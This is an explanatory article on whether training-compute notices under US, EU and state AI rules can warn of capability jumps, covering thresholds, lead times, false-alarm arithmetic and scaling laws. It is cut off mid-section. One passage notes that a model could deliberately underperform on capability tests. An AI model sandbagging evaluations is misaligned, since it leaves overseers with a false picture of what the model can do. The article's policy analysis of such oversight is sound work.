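# Training-compute notices as an early warning of jumps in AI capability

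## Training compute, reporting thresholds and the notices governments receive

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, several governments have set compute thresholds, which are amounts of training compute above which a model's developer takes on extra duties. Under some of these rules, the developer must report the training run to a public authority in a compute notice. These notices appeal to officials because they might warn of a jump in AI capability while the new model is still in training. Developers have to plan very large runs well ahead, and such runs have tended to produce the most capable models. Whether notices can give this warning depends partly on what developers must report and at what point in the run, and the rules require less on both counts than their thresholds suggest.

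### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The American rules count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't stay under a threshold by switching to whole-number arithmetic. A FLOP count is a total, which is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers quote in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance that a car has travelled. A small cluster of chips running for a year can perform as many operations as a large one running for a month, and a compute threshold treats the two alike.

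Developers use this compute in stages. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Post-training covers everything the developer does to the weights afterwards, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, which also uses compute.

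There is no agreed standard for which of these stages "training compute" includes. According to the same article, most estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out trial runs and post-training, but the EU and California rules also count later training.

For pre-training, a short formula gives a good estimate. When a model processes one token, it uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then requires a pass backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. The sum is 6 FLOP for every parameter and every token:

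training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

In this formula, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For a model that uses only part of its network for each token, N counts only the active parameters.

Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024:

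6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta trained its model with nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. It would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the American threshold.

Both N and D are design choices, so a developer can calculate the training compute before the run begins. The law journal article lists this among the main reasons for regulating by compute, along with outsiders' ability to check the figure afterwards. A second method multiplies the number of chips by the speed that each sustains and by the length of the run. Suppose that a cluster has 16,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Together they perform 6.4 × 10^18 per second, so the example run takes about 69 days, and the running total passes 10^25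 after 18 days. The plan shows before the first day that the run will pass 10^25, so a legal deadline that runs from the plan starts at least 18 days earlier than one that runs from the running total.

Inference needs no backward pass and takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. For the example model, a thousand-token answer takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, so about 47 billion such answers would match the training run's compute. Popular systems reach similar totals, and according to the article, inference at scale can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. The thresholds don't count the compute used to run a finished model for its users.

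### Notices and coverage definitions

Legislators have used compute thresholds in two ways. In some rules, a developer that crosses the threshold, or plans to, must tell an authority about the training run. In others, the threshold only determines which developers the law covers, and their duties are triggered by other events, such as the release of a model or an accident involving one. The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse because both use the figure 10^26. If a law only requires developers above 10^26 to publish a safety report on release, the government may not learn about a model while it is being trained.

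Seven measures matter here: a US executive order and the draft regulation that would have carried it out, the EU's AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a bill now before the US Congress.

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Notice of a training run? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Yes, including planned runs | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
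| US Commerce Department proposed rule (2024) | 10^26 | Yes, quarterly, looking six months ahead | Never became final |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Yes, within two weeks | In force |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | No, but developers file a company disclosure statement | Takes effect in January 2027 |
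| US FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | 10^26 | No, but large developers register | Pending in the House |

### The American notice that lapsed

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110*, published in the Federal Register on November 1, 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a dual-use foundation model, meaning a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Until the department set its own technical criteria, the threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because these models are much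 smaller and officials feared a more specific harm from them.

The reporting duty began when a company intended to train a model, so the company had to report before training started and keep reporting after that. It had to describe its current and planned training, the measures that protected the process from intruders, and who owned and held the model's weights. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. None of these items was a forecast of what the model would be able to do. The test results came closest, but a company could not produce them until it had something to test.

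The order also required anyone who acquired or built a computing cluster with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its full theoretical speed, but real training runs reach only a fraction of that speed.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a regulation to make this reporting routine. A company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The first notice would have been short. The bureau would then have sent questions about the training, the weights and the red-team results, and most of the information would have come from the company's answers, due within 30 days.

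If a company had planned a run half a year ahead, such a notice would probably have arrived before training began, but the quarterly calendar left gaps. Suppose a company decided in early January on a run that would start on February 1. With 40,000 chips of the kind in the example above, a run of 10^26 operations takes 72 days, so it would end on April 14, one day before the company's first-quarter notice was due. Few companies decide on a run of this size only a month ahead, if only because the cluster takes longer than that to build, and the proposed rule covered clusters too. But the rule's text allowed this case, and faster hardware would have made it more common.

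The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation ended the only general duty in American law to report a training run because of its size. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, a note from the law firm Linklaters, interprets the revocation as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation.

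### The European notice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has what the Act calls high-impact capabilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". This requirement has applied since August 2025.

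The second starting point makes the notice due earlier. The Act's preamble notes that developers allocate compute up front, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. In the example run, a provider that had fixed its parameters and tokens in advance would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of fixing them, and that deadline might fall before training begins. If the two weeks started only when the running total passed 10^25, on day 18, the deadline would be day 32. Either deadline falls more than a month before the run ends, and post-training and testing still follow.

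The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. For the compute presumption, this is essentially a compute figure and the calculation behind it. A provider may add arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Act does not require it to say in the notice what it expects a large run to achieve. Fuller duties to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents apply once the model is classified as posing systemic risk, a process that the notice starts.

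It is also unclear how far the duty covers a model that a developer trains and keeps for its own use, because the duty falls on a "provider", which the Act defines as one that places a model on the European market. A developer that has not yet decided whether to sell in Europe could argue that it does not have to give notice yet.

### Three state laws that use the same number

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained such a model or "initiated the training of" one, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. A company thus comes under the law when it starts a training run of that size, months before it has a product, but the statute does not require it to notify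 the state at that point.

National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) describes what the law requires of covered companies. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. These large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks they find in their own internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. The summaries are the closest the law comes to giving the state early information about unreleased models, but they concern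 models that already work well enough for the developer's staff to use.

A company's first framework shows that the company considers itself covered, but the state's files contain no separate record of each later run above 10^26 until the model is released. The definitions may change, since California's Department of Technology reviews them every year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria for the review, including whether the state could determine earlier who is covered and whether outsiders could verify it.

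New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, both take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as substantially harmonized and likely to work as a national standard in practice, because developers deploy their models in all three states. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the laws' common elements, but not notice of a training run.

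Illinois comes closest to requiring notice before a training run. As DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law, a covered developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and payment of a fee. Because this covers development, the developer must file before training begins. But the clause requires only that the statement be current, not that the developer file a new one for each run. An Illinois official could therefore learn from the register which companies build frontier models, but not whether one of them had just begun a run ten times larger than its last.

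The report that follows on release would not give the amount of training compute either. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* lists its contents as the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and modalities, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Even after release, the public record may therefore show only that a developer treats its model as above 10^26.

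### Federal law in December 2026

No federal statute requires a compute notice. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main candidate for a federal frontier law, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses compute to define its coverage, as the state laws do. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise it by regulation but not lower it.

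The bill would require large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. A company qualifies as one if, over the preceding three years, it had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would register its names and addresses, its principal owners and three points of contact. It would renew the registration once a year, or sooner if those details changed or a frontier model changed hands, but would not have to renew when it started a new training run. A company that newly qualifies would have 90 days to register, or until one year after enactment if that is later, so even this registration could arrive three months into its first covered run.

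Other parts of the bill would give the government some information before a model is released. Large developers would report on catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models every three months, or on another schedule agreed with the Under Secretary. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier with access to their unredacted records. The verifier would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months and would take the company's development work into account. These reports might well mention a large training run in progress, but the bill does not require them to. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Without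 notice of individual runs, the Secretary would depend on verifiers, incident reports and the developers themselves to learn that such a model was being developed.

The bill has made little progress. LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In August, a cosponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee markup in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). By late November the sponsors were rewriting the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a new outline on November 19 under which state laws more protective than the bill would survive, and that the full text had yet to appear. The July version barred states from imposing new substantive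 obligations on developers in matters of frontier transparency, which might have prevented a state from requiring training-run notices. The November outline would presumably allow a state to require them. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The White House has set up a review of AI models that does not rely on training compute. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on June 2. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, the order instructs officials to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Pillsbury, another law firm, writes that the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model has reached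 that score. Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may also decline, because the order rules out any mandatory license or preclearance.

In the voluntary review, officials examine a model that already exists and can measure its abilities directly, but they do so near the end of the process and only if the developer comes forward. Under the 2023 order, they would have received a compute notice while a training run was still planned, with little idea of what it would produce. The administration settled the details of the voluntary review in August. It had still not published them on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether participating developers also tell the government about runs in progress.

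## When a notice counts as an early warning

Officials learn from a compute notice only that a developer is using a large amount of computation to train a model. Whether this warns them of a jump in capability depends on what they count as a jump and how often jumps coincide with large training runs. A notice is also too late to be a warning if it arrives after the developer's own staff have begun using the model.

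### Two kinds of capability jump

A capability jump can mean a rise in what the best AI systems can do that is clearly above the recent trend. It can also mean the first time a system reaches a level that a government cares about, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A model can meet one definition without meeting the other.

Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the AI company Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was a jump above the trend. In its *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests on the model, Anthropic combined scores from hundreds of benchmarks (standardized tests) into one number per model, using a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability on a common scale. It plotted the scores of its own best models against time and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The later line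 was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three past models marked the break. Mythos Preview's own score is uncertain because few existing benchmarks are hard enough to measure it well, but Anthropic concluded that the company's progress had sped up.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity and includes models from several companies. It combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend since early 2025 predicted, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Officials who adopt this definition still have to decide how many months ahead count as a jump.

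Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of the AI research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model meets that threshold if it compresses two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic reached this judgment mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the researchers and engineers who used it every day, but the company was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. A government worried about automated AI research would therefore record a rise above the trend but no crossing of the threshold. One worried about hacking might well record both, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own, and Anthropic withheld it from general release largely for that reason.

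ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI model that carries out tasks with a web browser and other tools, comes closer to the opposite case. Fortune (2025) reported at its release in July 2025 that it was the first product OpenAI had rated "high" for biological risk, a level OpenAI defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model from the same family as the company's earlier o3 that performed about equally to o3 on many tests. On short factual questions, ChatGPT agent answered 91% correctly and o3 with web browsing answered 95%. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "high" level and applied the rating as a precaution. A government that counted this as a jump would have dated it by a company's cautious judgment, without a sharp rise in test scores to confirm it.

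The choice of definition affects what officials can learn from a notice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest run grows tenfold in about 20 months. If capability rises with compute, the capability trend already reflects this growth, so a run ten times larger than the record of 20 months earlier is ordinary progress. Officials would have reason to expect a rise above the trend only if a run outpaced the usual growth. To identify such a run, they need to know its size, because runs of 1.1 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations both exceed the American threshold.

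Even without a jump, steady progress will eventually carry some model past a level of concern. A notice alone could help to date that crossing if officials had set the threshold near the amount of compute at which the dangerous ability appears. No one knew that amount when governments chose 10^25 and 10^26 as thresholds.

### A filter or an alarm

A compute threshold can work as a filter that selects models for closer examination, or as an alarm that forecasts a jump in capability. A filter works if it catches most of the risky models and selects few enough for officials to examine properly, even if many of them turn out to be harmless. An alarm has to meet a higher standard, because each notice should give officials good reason to expect something unusual.

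Heim and Koessler, whose paper is among the most detailed defenses of compute thresholds, argue that a threshold should serve "only" as an initial filter. They reason that more training compute correlates with lower loss (the model's error in predicting data), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. They conclude that a compute figure should trigger light duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model, and that the test results should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

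They compare this with other screening rules. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates. Regulators use the user count to select platforms for scrutiny, not to forecast harm.

Heim and Koessler come close to treating training compute as an early warning. They argue that models trained with more compute than any before are the most important to cover, because they may have dangerous capabilities nobody has seen, and that watching them gives a government some sense of what is coming. But they also describe those capabilities as hard to predict. Under their proposal, officials examine the largest models because they can't tell from the compute what those models will do.

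Later work has mostly kept compute thresholds to this narrower role. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls them "at best" an initial filter. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that they can miss smaller models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is even more skeptical, concluding that if governments use such thresholds at all, they may work best as a first screen that requires few resources. *Beyond Training* (2026) accepts them as a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but not as a way to govern what happens once the model is finished.

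Proposals to halt AI development more clearly treat compute as an alarm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports compute thresholds because they let governments step in before potentially uncontrollable capabilities emerge. A government that stops a run at a set number of operations has no finished model to test, so it has to treat the number of operations as the evidence of danger. The white paper concedes that compute is an indirect proxy and that better algorithms will lower the amount a dangerous model needs, and it calls for thresholds that regulators can revise quickly.

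A fixed threshold can also become less useful as an early warning as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler found that, as of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, and they placed the largest existing models between 10^25 and 10^26. A notice under the American order would then have meant a run larger than any on record, which is about as strong a warning as a compute figure can give. Once many developers train above 10^26, the same notice will no longer indicate an unusually large run.

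### The premises behind the alarm

The step from "a developer has reported a large run" to "a jump in capability is coming" rests on five premises:

1. Capability follows training compute, so a model from a much larger run will be able to do things that earlier models could not.
2. The relation is stable over time, so a given number of operations stands for about the same capability next year as it does now.
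3. The gain comes from the counted run, and not from later work on the model or from the way people use it.
4. Jumps cross the line, meaning that the models that bring them take more compute than the threshold.
5. The notice comes early enough for a government to use it.

An official who reads in a notice that a company is training a model with 3 × 10^26 operations might start to prepare for a model that can break into well-defended computer networks. If capability doesn't follow compute closely, the model may be no better than its predecessors, and the official will have prepared for nothing. If training methods have improved much since the government set the threshold, a smaller run may already have produced a model that can do this without requiring a notice. The ability may also come from a few weeks of reinforcement learning on a model that the company reported a year ago, long after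 the official filed the notice away. Even if none of these problems arises, the notice may arrive in the week the company's staff start using the model, which leaves little time to prepare.

These failures tend to occur together. A better training method lowers the compute that a given ability requires, which also makes it easier for a jump in capability to stay below the reporting threshold. So an official can't assume that the five premises will fail independently.

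The filter requires only that most of the dangerous models lie above the threshold and that officials have time to examine them before release. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Developers must need large, monitored clusters to train advanced models, and the models they can train below the threshold must remain harmless. Both conditions can hold even if a run above the threshold produces nothing remarkable. But they depend on jumps in capability coming from runs above the threshold, and if jumps come from smaller runs, neither the filter nor the alarm works.

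### The case for compute notices

Training compute is attractive mainly because developers can calculate it in advance, unlike the alternatives. Direct tests of capability need at least a partly trained model, and the number of users is unknown until release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that regulating by capability would be more direct, but that people often discover what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it. Heim and Koessler add that companies have strong reasons of their own to estimate the compute correctly, since a frontier run ties up tens of thousands of chips and they have to budget for it.

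Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the customer's total without seeing the training data or the model's design. Independent testers of a model's capabilities need far more access, and Heim and Koessler note that a developer, or even the model itself, could deliberately underperform on the tests. By contrast, the obvious way to stay below a training-compute threshold is to train a smaller model or train it for less time, which makes the model weaker if the techniques stay the same. The check is harder where a developer owns its data centers, because officials would probably need the developer's own records.

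Notices also show who is building models and at what scale. Heim and Koessler estimated that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for a run of 10^26, excluding salaries and experiments before the final run. Few companies will spend that much on one model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* counted only a handful of companies capable of frontier runs in 2025, each making one or two a year. Such a short list is useful to a government even if compute predicts nothing about capability, because it tells officials whose model weights foreign spies would want to steal and whom to call after an accident.

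*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an autumn 2024 article in the AI publication Transformer, goes further towards prediction. It is about "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that AI models lack today but may soon acquire. The most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, and the leading companies were planning still larger runs. The article therefore argues that new dangers would probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute, and that governments should have those models tested. It suggests a threshold above the training compute of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, and below the amount expected for its successor. If tests on the new models found nothing dangerous, officials could raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

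Transformer has a good reply to critics who would rather measure danger directly. Testing every model would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that plainly pose no such risk, which large companies could afford but many startups could not, so someone has to decide which models to test. This is still a good argument for a filter. But a compute filter will catch new dangers only if they appear first in the largest training runs, and this was easier to assume in 2024. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

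The article addressed some of this in advance. It proposed that governments might also count the compute used for reinforcement learning and inference, or extend the rules to any model that matches the capabilities of those above the threshold. It called the second option "a bit of a fudge". That option would cover capable models that the threshold misses, but it can't provide early warning, because a developer finds out that its model matches larger ones only by testing it.

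### Lead time

Lead time is the period between a notice and the point when anyone, including the developer's own staff, can use the model's new capability. It covers whatever remains of the training run, post-training, and any testing the developer completes before giving its staff access. Staff can get access well before the model is released.

Signs during training suggested to Anthropic that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review before it let staff use an early version widely. Internal use began on February 24, 2026, and the public announcement came on April 7, so a lead time measured to the announcement rather than to the start of internal use would be 42 days too long. The model was also still improving during this period. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint, about as good as GPT-5.5 at cybersecurity tasks, from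 the much stronger version that selected partners received in April.

If post-training after the 69-day example run on 16,000 chips takes another 30 days and the internal review takes one, a provider that gives notice at the start of training leaves the government 100 days. A provider that waits until its running total of compute has passed the European threshold, and then uses the full two weeks, gives notice on day 32 and leaves 68 days. If it also lets staff use a version taken ten days into post-training, after the same one-day review, the government has only 48 days between the notice and that first use.

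With 64,000 of the same chips, the run takes only about 17 days and passes 10^25 in the middle of day 5. A notice due two weeks after that could arrive as late as day 19, after the run has ended. Only a deadline counted from the developer's plan would bring the notice in before training ends.

The lead time a government needs depends on what it plans to do. A few days may be enough to arrange access for testers, but repairing the world's software takes much longer. After Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI notes that heavier spending on the search probably caused part of the rise. Still, the work was growing in its second month, and a government that wanted defenders to finish before such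 a model came into use would have needed to start them several months earlier. A notice filed at the planning stage might allow for that. But a plan contains a compute figure and very little evidence about the model's hacking ability, so officials would have to ask companies to spend heavily based on that figure alone.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Even a prompt notice is a weak warning if no jump follows most notices. One can judge a warning system by sorting past cases into four groups. A hit is a jump that a notice preceded, a miss is a jump without a notice, and a false alarm is a notice that no jump followed. The fourth group, models that appeared with neither a notice nor a jump, is easy to overlook but must be counted too.

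The strength of a notice as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (share of jumps that had a notice) ÷ (share of other releases that had a notice)

A ratio of 1 means that notices are equally common before jumps and before ordinary releases, so officials learn nothing from a notice. The higher the ratio, the more a notice should raise their estimate of the odds of a jump. They calculate the new odds by multiplying their earlier odds by the ratio.

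The following numbers are invented. Suppose developers release 100 models, 5 of which are jumps, and notices precede 4 of those 5. Before any notice, a given release has a 5% chance of being a jump, or odds of 1 to 19. The table compares a threshold that produces 20 notices with one that produces 60.

| | 20 notices | 60 notices |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4 | 4 |
| Misses | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 16 | 56 |
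| Neither notice nor jump | 79 | 39 |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.75 | 1.36 |
| Chance of a jump after a notice | 20% | 6.7% |
| Chance of a jump without a notice | 1.25% | 2.5% |

With 20 notices, 4 of the 5 jumps (80%) and 16 of the 95 other releases (about 17%) had one. The ratio of these shares is 4.75. Multiplying the initial 1-to-19 odds of a jump by that ratio gives 1 to 4, or a 20% chance, four times the base rate. With 60 notices, the share among the other releases rises to 59% and the ratio falls to 1.36. The chance of a jump after a notice is then less than 7%, hardly different from the 5% officials would have assumed without one.

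Under both systems, notices preceded 80% of the jumps, but an official can't decide whether to act on the next notice from that hit rate alone. For a notice to make a jump as likely as not, the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate would have to be 19. In this example, that allows at most 4 false alarms among the 95 ordinary releases.

The two systems look much better as filters. An agency with 20 notices can examine a fifth of all releases and still see four of the five jumps, although 16 of its 20 examinations will find nothing unusual. With 60 notices, it can still skip 40 models and miss only one jump. This may be enough for an agency that only has to decide where to send its testers, but one that has to decide whether to put hospitals and power companies on alert would probably start ignoring the notices after the first dozen false alarms.

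A real record would be harder to interpret than the invented one. Jumps are rare, and with only five of them, one more miss would lower the hit rate from 80% to 60%. It would take years to learn whether this was bad luck or a fault in the system. The counts also depend on how large a rise in capability qualifies as a jump, so officials who choose the cutoff after seeing the results can make the same notices look good or bad.

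### How many notices to expect

The number of false alarms depends largely on how many models pass the threshold, and forecasters expect more models to pass it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81. Kumar and Manning project the total compute that developers will use for training and divide it among models of different sizes roughly as developers have in the past.

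The median for 10^26 averages about 20 models a year from 2025 to 2028, though Kumar and Manning expect each year to add more models than the year before. This growth makes each notice a weaker warning unless jumps become more frequent at the same pace. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that notices precede two jumps every year. If developers send 10 notices in a year, one in five is followed by a jump, but if they send 40, only one in twenty is.

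The forecast relies on past habits, which may change. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that at least one developer has found it can get more from smaller runs. If others find the same, fewer models will pass 10^26 than Kumar and Manning expect. There would then be fewer false alarms, but more of the jumps would probably come without a notice.

A government can try to catch those jumps by lowering the threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. Going by the forecast's medians, about twice as many models will pass 10^25 as pass 10^26. In the invented example, if the lower threshold doubled the notices from 20 to 40 and caught the fifth jump as well, the chance of a jump after a notice would fall from 20% to 12.5%. The filter would then miss no jumps, but it would create twice the work, and each notice would be a weaker warning.

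The other way to limit the number of models covered is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for example as one tenth of that run's compute. Kumar and Manning find that such a rule would cover a steady number of models, with a median of 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028, because the threshold rises as the field grows. The share of false alarms would then not automatically rise, and each notice would still mean that a developer was working near the top of the current range of training compute.

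But the moving threshold would rise even as better methods reduced the compute needed for any particular ability. Heim and Koessler note that regulators would have to lower a threshold as algorithms improve to keep it tied to a fixed level of capability. They also give a reason to raise it, which is that better algorithms bring more and smaller developers above any fixed line. A moving threshold would keep the list of developers short. That suits officials looking for a rise above the trend, if such rises do come from the largest runs. For officials worried about a fixed level of danger, such as a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold would move further from that level every year.

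## How closely capability follows training compute

People expect large training runs to bring new abilities mainly because of scaling laws, which are equations fitted to the results of many training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes how regulators have relied on them. If scaling laws roughly predict what a run will produce, officials can work out from its inputs what kind of advance is coming and prepare for it. But scaling laws predict a model's error on text, and it is far less certain how much officials can infer from that error about the model's abilities.

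### What scaling laws predict

Researchers call this error the loss. Before each token of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the text. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 50% every time would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. (Perplexity, a candidate for an official yardstick of AI capability, is the exponential of the loss.)

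Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. They also varied the shape of the network, which hardly affected the loss on text that the models had not seen. Loss followed a power law in compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by the same factor. When the compute was well divided between parameters and tokens, the exponent was about 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a fall of 11%.

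This simple law can't hold forever, because it would eventually take the loss to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted an equation with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the lowest possible loss, which is due to the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

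The published constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the equation. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the error worse. The published equation implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected one is consistent with the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for their own best model.

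| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.3478 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.3658 |

Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, ten times the compute therefore allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
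|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.960 | |
| 10^25 | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10^26 | 913 billion | 18 trillion | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 1.859 | 0.021 |

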